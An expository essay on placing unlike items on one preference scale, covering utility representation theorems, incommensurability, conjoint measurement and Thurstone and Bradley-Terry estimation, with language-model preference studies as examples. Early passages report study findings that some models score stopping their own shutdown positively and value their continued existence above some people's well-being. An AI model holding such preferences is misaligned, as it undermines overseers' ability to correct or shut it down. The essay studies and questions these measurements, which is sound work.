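# Putting different kinds of things on one preference scale

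## What does it mean to put different kinds of things on one preference scale?

A preference scale gives each item a number, with higher numbers for more preferred items. Making a scale for one kind of thing is fairly easy. Most people prefer more money to less, for example, so sums of money can be ranked by size. A scale that includes money, lives, hours of work and acts of government is harder to make. Researchers build such scales by asking for many choices between two items at a time, then finding the numbers that best account for the answers. Psychologists have done this with people since the 1920s, and several groups now do it with large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude.

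In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) gave language models pairs drawn from 500 short descriptions of outcomes, asked which they preferred, and fitted a number to each description. One figure shows five of these outcomes on a single line: receiving a ceramic coffee mug, receiving $5,000, spending three hours translating legal documents, stopping an attempt to shut the model down, and physicists discovering a new fundamental particle. Their numbers are −0.76, −0.64, −0.49, 0.31 and 0.92.

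It is easy to read a lot into a line like that. The order seems to show what the model would give up for what. The gaps look meaningful too. The third and fourth numbers are 0.80 apart and the second and third only 0.15, so one step seems more than five times as large as the other. Three of the numbers are negative, which suggests outcomes that the model would rather avoid. With survival and cash on the same line, a reader will soon want to know how much money it would take for a model to let someone switch it off. The Center for AI Safety, where most of the study's authors work, said in its *AI Safety Newsletter #48* that some models implicitly rank human lives by country and put their own continued existence above the well-being of certain people.

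Each of these readings needs its own support, and everyday words such as "prefer" and "value" tend to blur them together.

### Items, preferences and scales

An item is anything that a question offers for comparison, whether an object, an outcome or a policy. Preferences between items can depend on details the question leaves out. In an example from an entry on preference in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, whether a person prefers a batch of wood or a crate of bricks depends on whether she wants warmth, a shelter or a sculpture. Similarly, as Mazeika and colleagues concede, their questions to language models set no common background, so a model whose answers presuppose that cancer is already cured may give a low score to the news that cancer has a cure.

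Items belong to the same kind if they differ mainly in the amount or quality of the same attributes. On the study's list of outcomes, receiving $10 and receiving $500,000 are of the same kind, while a rise in interest rates and receiving a kayak are of different kinds.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses "preference" to mean a subjective comparative evaluation of the form "Agent A prefers X to Y". Ordinary speech is looser. Hausman (2012) observes in *Preferences, Comparative Evaluations, and Reasons* that a waiter may ask "Which would you like?" without using the word, and that people find out about preferences by asking what someone would choose, what they like better or what they think would be better. The answers can differ. A diner may like the cheesecake better, think the fruit salad would be better for him, and order whatever the rest of the table is having. A choice is therefore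 sometimes poor evidence of a preference. An answer to a question about hypothetical outcomes is even less direct evidence, which is why *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026) classes the preferences in *Utility Engineering* as stated rather than revealed.

Indifference means valuing two items equally. For example, a shopper may be indifferent between two cans of the same soup at the same price, but taking ten cents off one would make her prefer it. According to *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026), a language model that is indifferent should split its probability evenly between the two answers, provided that it has no bias towards whichever option comes first. However, an even split does not reliably show indifference. Someone torn between two jobs might also pick each of them half the time, and a small raise in one could leave her just as torn. This is a preferential gap,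 a lack of preference that a small improvement does not resolve.

A person has complete preferences if, for any two items, she either prefers one or is indifferent between them. Economists often assume that people have complete preferences. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy says that in many everyday cases people neither have them nor need them.

The idea of an unobserved line behind the choices goes back to the psychologist Louis Thurstone. People can judge which of two handwriting specimens is better, even though there is no instrument for measuring the excellence of handwriting. In *A Law of Comparative Judgment*, published in 1927, Thurstone gave each specimen a position on what he called a psychological continuum and worked out how to infer the positions from the judgments. Such a line is called a latent scale, and an item's number on it is the item's utility. Utility in this sense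 doesn't measure anyone's welfare or moral worth. In *The Measurement of Value*, Thurstone described his unit of measurement as "frankly subjective" but pointed out that the method still allows formal checks of internal consistency.

How much the numbers mean depends on the type of scale. The finishing order of a race is an ordinal scale, because it ranks the runners but doesn't show how far apart they finished. The stopwatch times form a cardinal scale, which also measures the gaps. Chang (2013), in *Incommensurability (and Incomparability)*, divides cardinal scales further, using the thermometer and the yardstick as examples. Water boils 180 Fahrenheit degrees above its freezing point, but 20°F is not twice as hot as 10°F, because the zero is arbitrary. A two-foot stick, though, is twice as long as a one-foot stick.

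Mazeika and colleagues state that coherent preferences fix a utility function only up to monotonic transformations, so any other numbers in the same order would represent the preferences equally well. The five numbers could be replaced with 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, and the step that looked five times as large as its neighbour would then be the same size. The sizes of the gaps are meaningful only under a further assumption, which in this study is that the distance between two items, together with how much each item's utility varies, determines how often a model picks one over the other.

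The minus signs mean even less, because adding 10 to all five scores wouldn't change any predicted choice. Some researchers deal with this by choosing an anchor. For example, the forum post *do llms have stable preferences*, which scores tasks that a model can take up or decline, follows Anthropic's practice of setting the score for opting out to zero. A negative score there means that the model chose the task less readily than it chose to opt out. Without an anchor, it means only that the item scored below an arbitrary zero.

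### What "incommensurable" has meant

An old objection to putting different kinds of things on one scale is that some pairs of things are incommensurable, so no scale could include both. The objection is hard to assess because philosophers have used "incommensurable" in several ways, six by Chang's count.

The Pythagoreans were the first to describe things as incommensurable, when they found that no ratio of whole numbers gives the length of a square's diagonal in terms of its side. (The real numbers later provided a common scale for both lengths.) Aristotle then applied the idea to values that lack a common unit, such as money might be thought to supply. Chang would reserve the word for this sense, in which two values are incommensurable if no cardinal scale measures both. This matters for public policy because if no single unit measures both the lives that a workplace rule would save and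 the cost of the safety equipment, cost-benefit analysis cannot compare them accurately. It may still be possible to rank things without such a unit. For example, oatmeal can be a better breakfast than cereal even if there is no fact about how much better.

Other philosophers, Joseph Raz among them, mean something more drastic: even the ranking is missing.

James Griffin used the word for what he called trumping, where any amount of one value, however small, is better than any amount of another. In Chang's example, the values are the use of one's limbs and the eating of chocolate, and no amount of chocolate makes up for losing even a little finger. It is odd to call this a failure of comparison, since it is very clear which is better. But trumping is hard to represent with numbers. Mazeika and colleagues acknowledge that strict moral constraints fit into real-valued utilities only if some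 of the values are infinite.

Two other uses of "incommensurable" are also compatible with ranking. Isaiah Berlin called justice and mercy incommensurable because nobody can fully realise both. Others use the word when a gain in one value does not compensate for a loss in another. Someone who takes a thrilling job far from her friends may judge it better overall and still have lost something that the job does not replace.

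From here on, "incommensurable" has the meaning used in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values*. Two items are incommensurable when neither is better and they are not equally good. They are incomparable when no positive value relation holds between them. This is a stronger condition because some philosophers think there is a fourth relation besides better, worse and equal, which Chang calls parity. Items are commensurable when they have a place in a common ranking, even an ordinal one. The oatmeal and the cereal are therefore commensurable in this sense, although Chang's own usage would allow the values behind them to be incommensurable.

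Such comparisons are always made in a particular respect, so one career may be better than another for financial security but incommensurable with it for the sense of purpose it gives. These terms all describe the value of the items, whereas a preferential gap is a feature of the chooser's preferences. Someone might have a preferential gap between two options even when one is plainly better.

### Three claims about a fitted scale

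Someone who looks at the line with the mug and the particle on it could be asserting any of the following.

1. The fitting claim: a single scale fits the choices.

2. The structure claim: the chooser's preferences themselves have a one-scale structure, so that every item has one position relative to all the others.

3. The value claim: the items really do stand in that order of value.

There is plenty of evidence for the fitting claim. The usual test is to set aside some choices, fit the scale to the rest, and count how many of the reserved choices it predicts. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) reports this held-out accuracy for seven language models and four sets of outcomes (religions, animals, countries and policies). The average was 94.4%, and the lowest of the 28 fits was 88.9%. But a scale that fits one question format may not fit another. *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments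 Are Not Self-Consistent* (2026) looked at flights, apartments and hotels, where price should provide a common scale in dollars. Across six models, answers to questions about an item persistently implied different underlying utilities from answers to questions comparing priced offers.

The fitting claim can also be fully true while the structure claim is false. Raz's best-known example, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy retells it, is a choice between a successful career as a lawyer and one as a clarinettist. Suppose a woman has no preference between them. She prefers a slightly better-paid legal career to the original one, but the extra pay does not make her prefer law to music. Now suppose a researcher accepts only "A" or "B" as an answer, and she privately decides to say music whenever she has no preference. She will pick the clarinet over law, the clarinet over better-paid law,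 and better-paid law over law. Scores of 3 for the clarinet, 2 for better-paid law and 1 for law reproduce all her answers, however often the questions are repeated.

Her preferences don't fit on a single scale. The scale would have to place the clarinet above, below or level with the original legal career. It can't be above or below, because she doesn't prefer either one to the other. It can't be level either, because then she would prefer the better-paid legal career to the clarinet, and she doesn't.

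The rule in this example is artificially neat, but looser habits have nearly the same effect. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) models a chooser with two utility functions, which in the career case might be one for income and one for artistic satisfaction. When she is forced to answer, she draws a weight for the trade-off between them from a Beta distribution (which covers values between 0 and 1) with mean *t* and strength *s*. When *s* is large, the weight hardly varies. With *t* = 0.6 and *s* = 999, its standard deviation is about 0.015, so her answers look very much like those of someone with a single utility function.

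The value claim can fail even when the other two hold. Imagine an official who always counts one American life as equal to five Norwegian lives and ranks everything else just as consistently. A scale can represent his preferences exactly, but that doesn't make an American life worth five Norwegian ones. *Utility Engineering* (Mazeika et al.) gives this exchange rate in a figure, as an example of the undesirable values that emerge in language models by default. The paper's remedy is to retrain a model until its answers match those of a simulated citizen assembly, with the rate at one to one. This remedy makes sense only to someone who thinks that the model has a scale and that the scale is wrong.

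How many of the claims a user needs depends on the job. Developers train language models with reward models, programs that score draft answers by how well people would like them, and for this they mostly need a good fit to human ratings. Psychologists usually want the structure claim as well. *The Measurement Papers of Louis Leon Thurstone* includes studies of attitudes towards the movies and of preferences among nationalities, which were done to learn about the people who answered. The same goes for attempts to measure the preferences of AI systems, such as the task scores that Anthropic published with Claude 4. In economics and health policy, people often make the value claim, since somebody will act on the result. Platypus Economics' *How Much Would You Pay to Prevent the AI Apocalypse?* starts with airbags, which add several hundred dollars to the price of a car and make death in a crash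 less likely. ETV Bharat's *Who Gets The Kidney?* (2026) describes a study in which researchers led by Hadi Hosseini at Penn State asked chatbots which of two patients should receive the only available kidney, and compared the answers with people's answers from earlier studies. Some versions of the question also allowed a coin flip. The chatbots almost never expressed indecision, though people often did.

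## What must preferences be like for one scale to represent them?

One scale can represent a chooser's preferences over a finite list of items if those preferences are complete and transitive. This holds whether the list contains only sums of money or mixes coffee mugs with kidney transplants.

A scale represents a chooser's preferences if it gives one item at least as high a number as another exactly when she finds it at least as desirable. Osborne and Rubinstein (2023), in *Models in Microeconomic Theory*, call such a scale a utility function. If her preferences over a list of items are complete and transitive, we can build one by giving each item the number of others on the list that she likes less. If she prefers A to B, then by transitivity she also prefers A to everything she likes less than B. A's count includes all those items and B itself, so it is higher than B's. If she is indifferent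 between A and B, she prefers both to the same items, so their counts are equal. Completeness guarantees that there are no other cases. Conversely, preferences that match a set of numbers must be complete and transitive, because any two numbers can be compared and "at least as large as" is transitive.

In their own proof, Osborne and Rubinstein remove the least preferred items from the list and score them 1, then remove the least preferred of what remains and score them 2, and so on. They apply this to a cinema with 40 rows of 50 seats, where a film-goer wants to sit as far back as possible and, within a row, as far to the left as possible. Her least preferred seat, at the right-hand end of the front row, gets 1, and her favourite gets 2,000. Her preferences are lexicographic, meaning that a lower-priority consideration counts only when the higher-priority one is tied, just as second letters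 affect dictionary order only among words with the same first letter. No move to the left would persuade her to sit one row further forward, yet her utilities are ordinary, evenly spaced whole numbers.

The two conditions are harder to meet than they sound. Osborne and Rubinstein asked people to compare nine holiday packages two at a time, in 36 questions. Only 15% of about 1,300 sets of answers were fully transitive. Wording caused some of the violations. A quarter of the participants were intransitive over three weekends in Paris, two of which were the same trip with its features listed in a different order. Many of the consistent participants gave answers that fit a simple rule, such as looking only at the price, or choosing by city and using the food to break ties. Perfect transitivity is therefore weak evidence that someone has weighed the features against one another.

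Transitivity can fail even for a person who has a scale in mind. Suppose she values three items at 0, 0.8 and 1.6 but is indifferent whenever the difference is 1 or less. She is indifferent between the bottom two and between the top two, yet prefers the top item to the bottom one. No utility function represents this pattern, because the two ties would require all three items to have the same utility.

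### Trumping on a finite list

Someone might rank six items from least to most preferred: receiving $100, $10,000 or $1 million, then rescuing one person, ten people or a hundred. Numbering them from the bottom gives them utilities of 1 to 6. At least three quite different people could have this ranking.

Anna ranks the rescue of even one person above any sum of money, a pattern Griffin called trumping. Ben thinks that a large enough sum would outrank the rescue of one person but that no sum would outrank the rescue of a hundred. Griffin called this weaker pattern, in which enough of one value outranks any amount of another, discontinuity. Carla trades money for rescues at $5 million per person. All three rank the items on the list the same way, since the largest sum on it is less than Carla's $5 million.

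A longer list can rule some of these people out. If the chooser ranks $20 million above a rescue, she isn't Anna. But no finite list can show that she is Anna, because her price for a rescue may be higher than the largest sum on the list. The list of 500 outcomes in *Utility Engineering* has the same limitation. If a model ranks every rescue on the list above every sum on it, rescues may trump any amount of money for that model, or its price may be higher than the largest sum listed.

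Adding every possible sum wouldn't help either. We can give *n* rescues a score of *n*, and *m* million dollars a score of *m*/(*m* + 1). The money scores keep rising but never reach 1, so any rescue beats any sum, as Anna thinks. For someone like Ben, we can score the money as 50*m*/(*m* + 100) instead. Then $100 million scores 25 and outranks the rescue of ten people, but no sum reaches 50. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes the related point that both of Griffin's patterns are compatible with measuring the values on a cardinal scale.

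Anna's ranking of the six items can also be written as a checklist of yes-or-no questions in order of priority. Is it a rescue? Is it the largest of its kind? Is it at least the middle one of its kind? The first question that has different answers for two items determines which one she prefers. Mandler, an economist at Royal Holloway, observes that any complete and transitive preference can take this form, given enough questions. So utilities and a strict order of priorities can describe exactly the same choices, and a good fit for one is not evidence against the other.

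### When the real numbers run out

If the list of items is infinite, preferences must meet a further condition, which the economist Gerard Debreu worked out in the 1950s. There must be a countable set of reference items, one whose members can be numbered first, second, third and so on. Whenever the chooser prefers A to B, at least one reference item must rank between them or tie with one of them. According to *Order-theoretic models for decision-making* (2024), complete and transitive preferences have a real-valued utility function if and only if they meet this condition. Such preferences over any countable list meet it, because the items themselves can serve as the reference items.

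Some lexicographic preferences cannot be represented on one scale. Suppose each item combines a level of health and a level of comfort, both anywhere from 0 to 1, and any gain in health outweighs any loss of comfort. Osborne and Rubinstein give a short proof, credited to a footnote in Debreu's 1954 paper, that no real-valued utility function represents these preferences.

1. Suppose that one did, and call it *u*. For every level of health *x*, the chooser prefers (*x*, 1) to (*x*, 0), so there is a gap between *u*(*x*, 0) and *u*(*x*, 1). Every such gap contains a fraction. Pick one and call it *q*(*x*).
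2. Now take a higher level of health, *x*′. The chooser prefers (*x*′, 0) to (*x*, 1), so the whole gap for *x*′ lies above the whole gap for *x*. The two gaps don't overlap, and *q*(*x*′) is a different fraction from *q*(*x*).
3. Every real number from 0 to 1 would therefore have its own fraction. Georg Cantor proved that this is impossible, because there are more real numbers than fractions. So *u* cannot exist.

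The proof uses only the highest and lowest levels of comfort, so comfort could be as simple as having a cup of coffee or not. The difficulty arises because the more important good varies continuously. A risk of death, for example, can take any value between 0 and 1. Rescues come in whole numbers, so Anna avoids the difficulty even when she ranks packages of rescues and money together. The number of rescues plus *m*/(*m* + 1) represents her preferences.

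No experiment offers uncountably many items, so none will run into this obstacle directly. It matters when a researcher extends a fitted scale to every possible amount of a good. The researcher can also avoid it by using utilities that aren't real numbers. Rizza, writing about non-Archimedean utilities (where one value can exceed every finite multiple of another), constructs many simple utility functions for the lexicographic ordering of the plane.

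### What makes the gaps meaningful

Counting yields only an ordinal scale. Carla's utilities could just as well be 1, 2, 3, 4,000, 4,001 and 4,002, which would make her seem to put human life in a class of its own. To make the gaps between the numbers meaningful, a researcher needs to know more than how the chooser ranks the items themselves.

Debreu (2013), in the 1960 paper *Topological methods in cardinal utility theory*, considers three situations in which cardinal utility arises: the objects of choice are uncertain, the act of choosing is itself random, or the options are made up of independent factors. Random choice is the basis of the Thurstonian and Bradley-Terry models, which need separate discussion. The other two situations apply even to someone who always makes the same choice between the same options.

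John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern worked out the case of uncertain outcomes in the 1940s. Suppose Carla ranks lotteries as well as certain outcomes, and that getting nothing has utility 0 and rescuing one person has utility 1. The utility of $1 million is then the chance of a rescue, with nothing otherwise, that she finds exactly as good as $1 million for certain. If that chance is 20%, the utility of $1 million is 0.2, and the step from $1 million up to a rescue is four times the step from nothing up to $1 million. This ratio means that she prefers the lottery to a certain $1 million once the chance of a rescue exceeds 20%.

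The method yields a single consistent set of numbers only if her preferences over lotteries satisfy four axioms. They must be complete and transitive. They must also satisfy independence, meaning that if she prefers one lottery to another, she still does after both are mixed in the same proportion with the same third lottery. The fourth axiom is continuity, which means that her preferences do not jump when the chances change by a vanishingly small amount. If all four hold, she ranks every lottery by its expected utility, which is the average of the utilities of its outcomes, weighted by their chances.

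We can multiply every value on the resulting scale by the same positive number and add a constant without changing the preferences it represents, much as we can convert Celsius to Fahrenheit. Multiplying Carla's 0, 0.2 and 1 by 10 and adding 5 gives 5, 7 and 15, and the upper gap is still four times the lower one. Squaring the original values gives 0, 0.04 and 1, which keeps the order but wrongly implies that she would accept a 4% chance of a rescue in place of $1 million.

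Trumping violates the continuity axiom only if it extends to chances. Suppose Anna prefers any chance of a rescue to any sum of money. She would take a one-in-a-thousand chance of a rescue over $10, and a one-in-a-million chance too. But if the chance falls to zero, she prefers the $10. Her preference flips at the limit, which continuity forbids. To represent her preferences, the utility of a rescue would have to be greater than any multiple of the utility of $10, and no real number is that large. This is how the infinite values arise that Mazeika and colleagues say strict moral constraints would need.

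If rescues trump money for Anna only when the outcomes are certain, she can satisfy all four axioms. With *m*/(*m* + 1) as her utility for money, she prefers any certain rescue to any certain sum, but prefers $1 million to a one-in-three chance of a rescue. We can therefore use questions about lotteries to distinguish her from an Anna for whom rescues trump money even under risk, although the two agree about every certain outcome. Most people seem closer to the Anna who will trade a chance of a rescue for money, at least where their own lives are concerned, since they will risk crossing a busy road to buy a newspaper.

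### Gaps without lotteries

R. Duncan Luce and John Tukey showed in 1964 that a cardinal scale doesn't require lotteries, a result Debreu had reached independently. Their theory, additive conjoint measurement, applies to items that combine two or more factors. Luce (1965) points out that it builds its scale from trade-offs between the factors, so it doesn't require joining items together the way rods are laid end to end to measure length.

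Suppose a flat-hunter cares about the number of rooms and the floor. We want to give each number of rooms and each floor a score so that the sum of the two scores ranks every flat correctly. Osborne and Rubinstein set an exercise in which this is impossible. The flat-hunter prefers five rooms on floor 12 to four rooms on floor 20, four rooms on floor 5 to two rooms on floor 12, and two rooms on floor 20 to five rooms on floor 5. Here is one complete ranking of nine flats that includes those preferences, with 9 as the best.

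| | Floor 5 | Floor 12 | Floor 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **2 rooms** | 1 | 2 | 5 |
| **4 rooms** | 3 | 6 | 7 |
| **5 rooms** | 4 | 8 | 9 |

The ranking is complete and transitive, so it has a utility function, and the numbers in the table are one. More rooms are always better on a given floor, and a higher floor is always better for a given size. Yet no room scores and floor scores add up to this order. Write R for the score of a number of rooms and F for the score of a floor. The first two preferences require

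R5 + F12 > R4 + F20 and R4 + F5 > R2 + F12.

Add the two inequalities together. R4 and F12 now appear on both sides, and cancelling them leaves

R5 + F5 > R2 + F20.

So she should prefer five rooms on floor 5 to two rooms on floor 20, but she ranks them the other way round, at 4 and 5 respectively. She has broken the requirement called double cancellation, named after the two terms that cancel.

If those two ranks are swapped, scores can be added to reproduce her ranking. For example, two, four and five rooms can score 0, 11 and 15, and floors 5, 12 and 20 can score 0, 10 and 12. The nine sums then fall in the same order as her ranking, and rooms and floors are measured in a common unit. Moving from floor 5 to floor 12 is worth 10 points and moving from two rooms to four is worth 11, so she would give up the higher floor for the extra rooms.

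Luce and Narens (1983) describe additive scales as unique up to a positive linear transformation, so the scores can be changed in the same ways as von Neumann and Morgenstern's utilities. The scores for rooms and floors must be multiplied by the same number, but each set can have its own constant added. This degree of uniqueness normally requires many finely graded levels, so that a change in one factor can be offset exactly by a change in the other. Nine flats are too few to fix the scores this tightly. If five rooms scored 20 instead of 15, the ranking of the flats would stay the same, but the fifth room would add 9 points instead of 4. *Unique Finite Conjoint Measurement* studies the special cases in which a finite set of comparisons does fix the scores.

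These limits apply to unlike goods as well. A researcher could offer packages that combine a sum of money with a number of rescues and test whether the two contribute independently. Separate outcomes, such as receiving a mug or discovering a particle, do not form a grid, so double cancellation cannot be tested on them. Narens and Luce (1986), in *Measurement*, define a scale's type by the symmetries of the structure it measures, meaning the ways of shifting its elements that preserve every relation among them. On this view, whether the gaps between utilities mean anything depends on the relations among the items, and reporting the utilities to two decimal places does not change that.

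### Preferences that need more than one function

So far we have assumed that the chooser has complete preferences. Von Neumann and Morgenstern conceded that real people may not. They mentioned that dropping completeness would lead to a "many-dimensional vector concept of utility", but they did not develop the idea.

In 1962 Robert Aumann kept the single function but weakened the conditions it must meet. An Aumann utility gives a higher expected value to whichever lottery the chooser prefers, and equal values to lotteries between which she is indifferent. If she neither prefers one lottery nor is indifferent, the function can rank them either way. Something similar is always possible for a finite list of options, as long as her strict preferences contain no cycles. Some complete ranking then agrees with all of those preferences, and numbering the options from worst to best in that ranking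 gives the function. But nobody can recover her preferences from the numbers, because they don't distinguish the rankings she holds from the ones the function has added.

*Expected Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom* (Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok 2001; journal version 2004) represents preferences with a set of utility functions instead of one. The chooser finds one lottery at least as good as another exactly when every function in the set gives it at least as high an expected utility. If the functions rank two lotteries in opposite orders, she does not rank them. The theorem still assumes transitivity, independence and a slightly stronger form of continuity. A 2002 version, signed with the pseudonym Manolo, explains that the set can represent one person's conflicting aims or several people who must decide together, such as the members of a coalition.

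Raz's choice between law and music can be represented with only two functions, perhaps one for income and one for artistic satisfaction. The table gives each career's score on both, along with two averages.

| Career | Function 1 | Function 2 | Average | Average with function 2 multiplied by 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law | 3 | 1 | 2 | 6.5 |
| Improved law | 3.1 | 1.1 | 2.1 | 7.05 |
| Music | 1 | 3 | 2 | 15.5 |

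Improved law beats law on both functions, so the chooser prefers it. Neither legal career beats music on both, and music doesn't beat either of them on both, so she has no preference between music and either legal career. The plain average gets this wrong because it makes her indifferent between law and music, so the small improvement is enough to rank improved law above music.

A different weighting doesn't help, because every weighting adds at least one ranking that she does not have. If function 1 has weight *w* and function 2 has weight 1 − *w*, improved law beats music when *w* is greater than 0.475 and loses to it when *w* is smaller. At exactly 0.475 they tie, but music beats ordinary law.

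The last column shows how arbitrary the average is. Multiplying one of the functions by 10 puts music far ahead on the average, but it changes none of her preferences, since it never changes which career scores higher on that function. Under the uniqueness theorem in the 2002 version, two sets of functions represent the same preferences when they generate the same collection of functions through positive multiples, sums, added constants and limits. The functions therefore have no fixed units relative to one another, so a plain average of them is no better justified than a weighted one.

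Still, each of these averages is an Aumann utility, because it ranks improved law above law. *A strict expected multi-utility theorem* (Gorno 2017) shows that the set can be chosen so that every function in it is an Aumann utility, and so respects all of the chooser's preferences. Only the agreement of all the functions in the set distinguishes her preferences from the rankings that a single function adds. A career adviser who maximises the average arrives at one career, whereas an adviser who uses the full set keeps both improved law and music, because nothing else on the list beats either.

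One might treat the functions as dimensions of value. In *Dimensions of Value*, Hedden and Muñoz defend Strong Pareto, the principle that one thing is better overall than another if it is better along one dimension and at least as good along the rest. Chang disagrees, because a life with more pleasure and just as much meaning might be worse for being unbalanced. Hedden and Muñoz reply that if balance matters, it should count as a dimension too. Suppose one life scores 50 for pleasure and 50 for meaning, and another scores 100 and 50. If balance is scored as minus twice the difference between pleasure and meaning, the lives score 0 and −100 for balance. The second life is now worse along one dimension, so Strong Pareto no longer implies that it is better overall. Improved law would still count as better than the original with balance included, since it gains equally on both functions and is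 therefore no less balanced.

Strong Pareto leaves open what happens when dimensions conflict, whereas Dubra and colleagues' rule treats any conflict among the functions as a lack of preference. If the two functions are income and artistic satisfaction themselves, no salary could make up for the slightest loss of artistic satisfaction. Few people are that undecided. A more plausible chooser might be unsure only whether to give income a weight of 0.4 or 0.6, and her two functions can then be the weighted averages. Law scores 1.8 and 2.2 on them, and music 2.2 and 1.8. Improved law, at 1.9 and 2.3, still leaves her without a preference. But a legal career that scored 3.5 on income and 1.5 on artistic satisfaction would get 2.3 and 2.7, and she would prefer it to music, even though music is still far ahead on artistic satisfaction.

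## How is a scale estimated from inconsistent choices?

People often answer the same question differently on different occasions, and so do language models. Researchers can use this inconsistency to estimate how far apart options are on a preference scale. If someone picks A over B 80% of the time and B over C 55% of the time, A is probably further ahead of B than B is of C. A single answer to each question wouldn't show this. The two standard methods for turning choice rates into distances are the Thurstonian and Bradley-Terry models.

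### Thurstone's law

On Thurstone's account, a handwriting specimen looks better at some times than at others. Each impression of it falls somewhere on the scale, and together the impressions form a normal distribution, or bell curve. The centre of the curve is the specimen's scale value, and Thurstone called the curve's standard deviation the discriminal dispersion. Someone comparing two specimens picks the one that makes the better impression at that moment. If the two curves overlap, they sometimes pick the specimen with the lower scale value.

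The difference between two such impressions also has a normal distribution, so the choice rate shows how far apart the two centres are. The law of comparative judgment is

S₁ − S₂ = x₁₂ √(σ₁² + σ₂² − 2rσ₁σ₂)

Here S₁ and S₂ are the scale values, σ₁ and σ₂ are the dispersions, and r is the correlation between the two impressions. x₁₂ is the choice rate converted into standard deviations of the normal curve, so 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes 1 and 98% becomes 2.

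The correlation r can be positive or negative. A judge in a generous mood may see more merit than usual in both specimens, which makes r positive. But a very fine specimen may make the one beside it look worse, which makes r negative. For complex items such as handwriting and children's drawings, Thurstone thought it safe to set r to zero.

Some such simplification is unavoidable because, if every pair of items could have its own correlation, there would always be more unknowns than choice rates. *A Law of Comparative Judgment* therefore sets out five cases, from the full equation to a very simple one. Case III sets the correlation r to zero but allows each item its own dispersion. Four items give six choice rates and six unknowns, so researchers need at least five items to have rates left over to test the model. Case V also assumes that all the dispersions are equal, which reduces the equation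 to S₁ − S₂ = 1.414 x₁₂. Thurstone recommended this case only for "rather coarse scaling". Mazeika and colleagues use the equivalent of Case III, with a separate mean and variance for each of their 500 outcomes.

### The Bradley-Terry model

Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry proposed their model in 1952. It gives each item a positive number γ, and the chance of choosing A over B is

γA / (γA + γB)

The odds of choosing A over B are therefore γA to γB. If we use the logarithms of these numbers as scores, the log-odds of choosing A over B equal A's score minus B's. Bradley (1982), in *Paired Comparisons*, traces the model back to Ernst Zermelo, who applied it to chess players in 1929.

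Luce derived the same formula in 1959 from an axiom about choices among any number of options. The axiom says that the odds of choosing one option over another stay the same whatever else is on offer. If coffee, tea and milk have values of 5, 3 and 2, someone choosing among all three takes coffee half the time. If milk is unavailable, she takes coffee five times in eight, and the odds of coffee against tea are still 5 to 3.

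Both are random utility models, in which an item's utility varies from choice to choice and the chooser picks whichever item has the higher utility at the time. In *The relationship between Luce's Choice Axiom, Thurstone's Theory of Comparative Judgment*, Yellott (1977) explains that Luce's axiom holds in a Thurstone-style model if the variation follows a skewed distribution called the double exponential instead of a normal distribution.

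The two models also make nearly the same predictions. For example, if A beats B 80% of the time and B beats C 70% of the time, the models predict nearly the same rate for A beating C.

If A is chosen over B 80% of the time and B over C 70% of the time, the Bradley-Terry model predicts how often A is chosen over C by multiplying the odds. A's odds against B are 4 to 1 and B's odds against C are 2.33 to 1, so A's odds against C are 9.33 to 1, or 90.3%. The equal-variance Thurstonian model instead converts the two percentages to z-scores, 0.842 and 0.524, and adds them. The sum is 1.366, which converts back to 91.4%.

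Telling these predictions apart with any confidence would take about 3,000 repetitions of the choice between A and C, even if the first two rates were known exactly. Bradley compares the choice between the models to the choice between logits and probits, two curves that statisticians use almost interchangeably. The biologist Richard Dawkins's 1969 threshold model predicts a slightly lower rate of 88% (1 − 2 × 0.2 × 0.3). According to Yellott, all three models fitted Dawkins's data very well.

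### Finding the best scores

Real choice rates rarely fit these rules exactly, so researchers use maximum likelihood estimation, which finds the scores that make the observed choices most probable. For the Bradley-Terry model, they multiply the probabilities of all the observed choices and find the values of γ that make the product largest.

Bradley works through a taste test of four variations of one product. The table shows how often each variation beat each of the others, along with the fitted values.

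| | Beat 1 | Beat 2 | Beat 3 | Beat 4 | All wins | Fitted γ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Variation 1** | – | 28 | 15 | 23 | 66 | 0.108 |
| **Variation 2** | 112 | – | 46 | 47 | 205 | 0.519 |
| **Variation 3** | 39 | 17 | – | not compared | 56 | 0.229 |
| **Variation 4** | 34 | 11 | not compared | – | 45 | 0.143 |

The calculation starts with a guess, such as 0.25 for each variation. To update a variation's value, the procedure takes each opponent in turn and divides the number of times the two met by the sum of their current values. It adds up the results and divides the variation's number of wins by that total. Variation 1 had 66 wins in 251 comparisons, so its new value is 66 ÷ (251 ÷ 0.5), or 0.131. Rescaling all four values to add up to 1 changes it to 0.137. Repeating the procedure lowers it to 0.108, and about ten rounds are usually enough. *MM Algorithms for Generalized Bradley–Terry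 Models* (Hunter, 2004) shows that each round raises the likelihood.

The fitted values imply that variation 2 beats variation 1 in 83% of comparisons, against 80% in the data. They also imply that variation 3 would beat variation 4 62% of the time, although nobody compared those two. Bradley's test showed no sign of a poor fit.

This ability to fill in missing comparisons makes long lists practical. The 500 outcomes that Mazeika and colleagues used form 124,750 pairs. By default, their method compares only 2*N* log₂ *N* pairs for *N* outcomes, which is roughly 9,000 here. It presents each pair 20 times, ten in each order, because a model may favour whichever option comes first. Another remedy is to estimate that bias. Hunter describes a version of the Bradley-Terry model with an extra number for home advantage in sport, which could also represent the advantage of being listed first. Other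 versions allow ties.

Asking a language model to rate each item directly would take far fewer questions than asking it to compare pairs, but the ratings tend to cluster on a few values. In *Measuring Scalar Constructs in Social Science with LLMs*, Licht, Sarkar and colleagues (2025) asked models to rate the negativity of American campaign advertisements from 1 to 9, and Llama 3.3 70B gave most of them a 1 or an 8. Across the paper's three sets of political texts, scores fitted to the models' pairwise comparisons were better measurements than the direct ratings, but averaging the possible ratings, weighted by the probability the model gave each one, worked better still.

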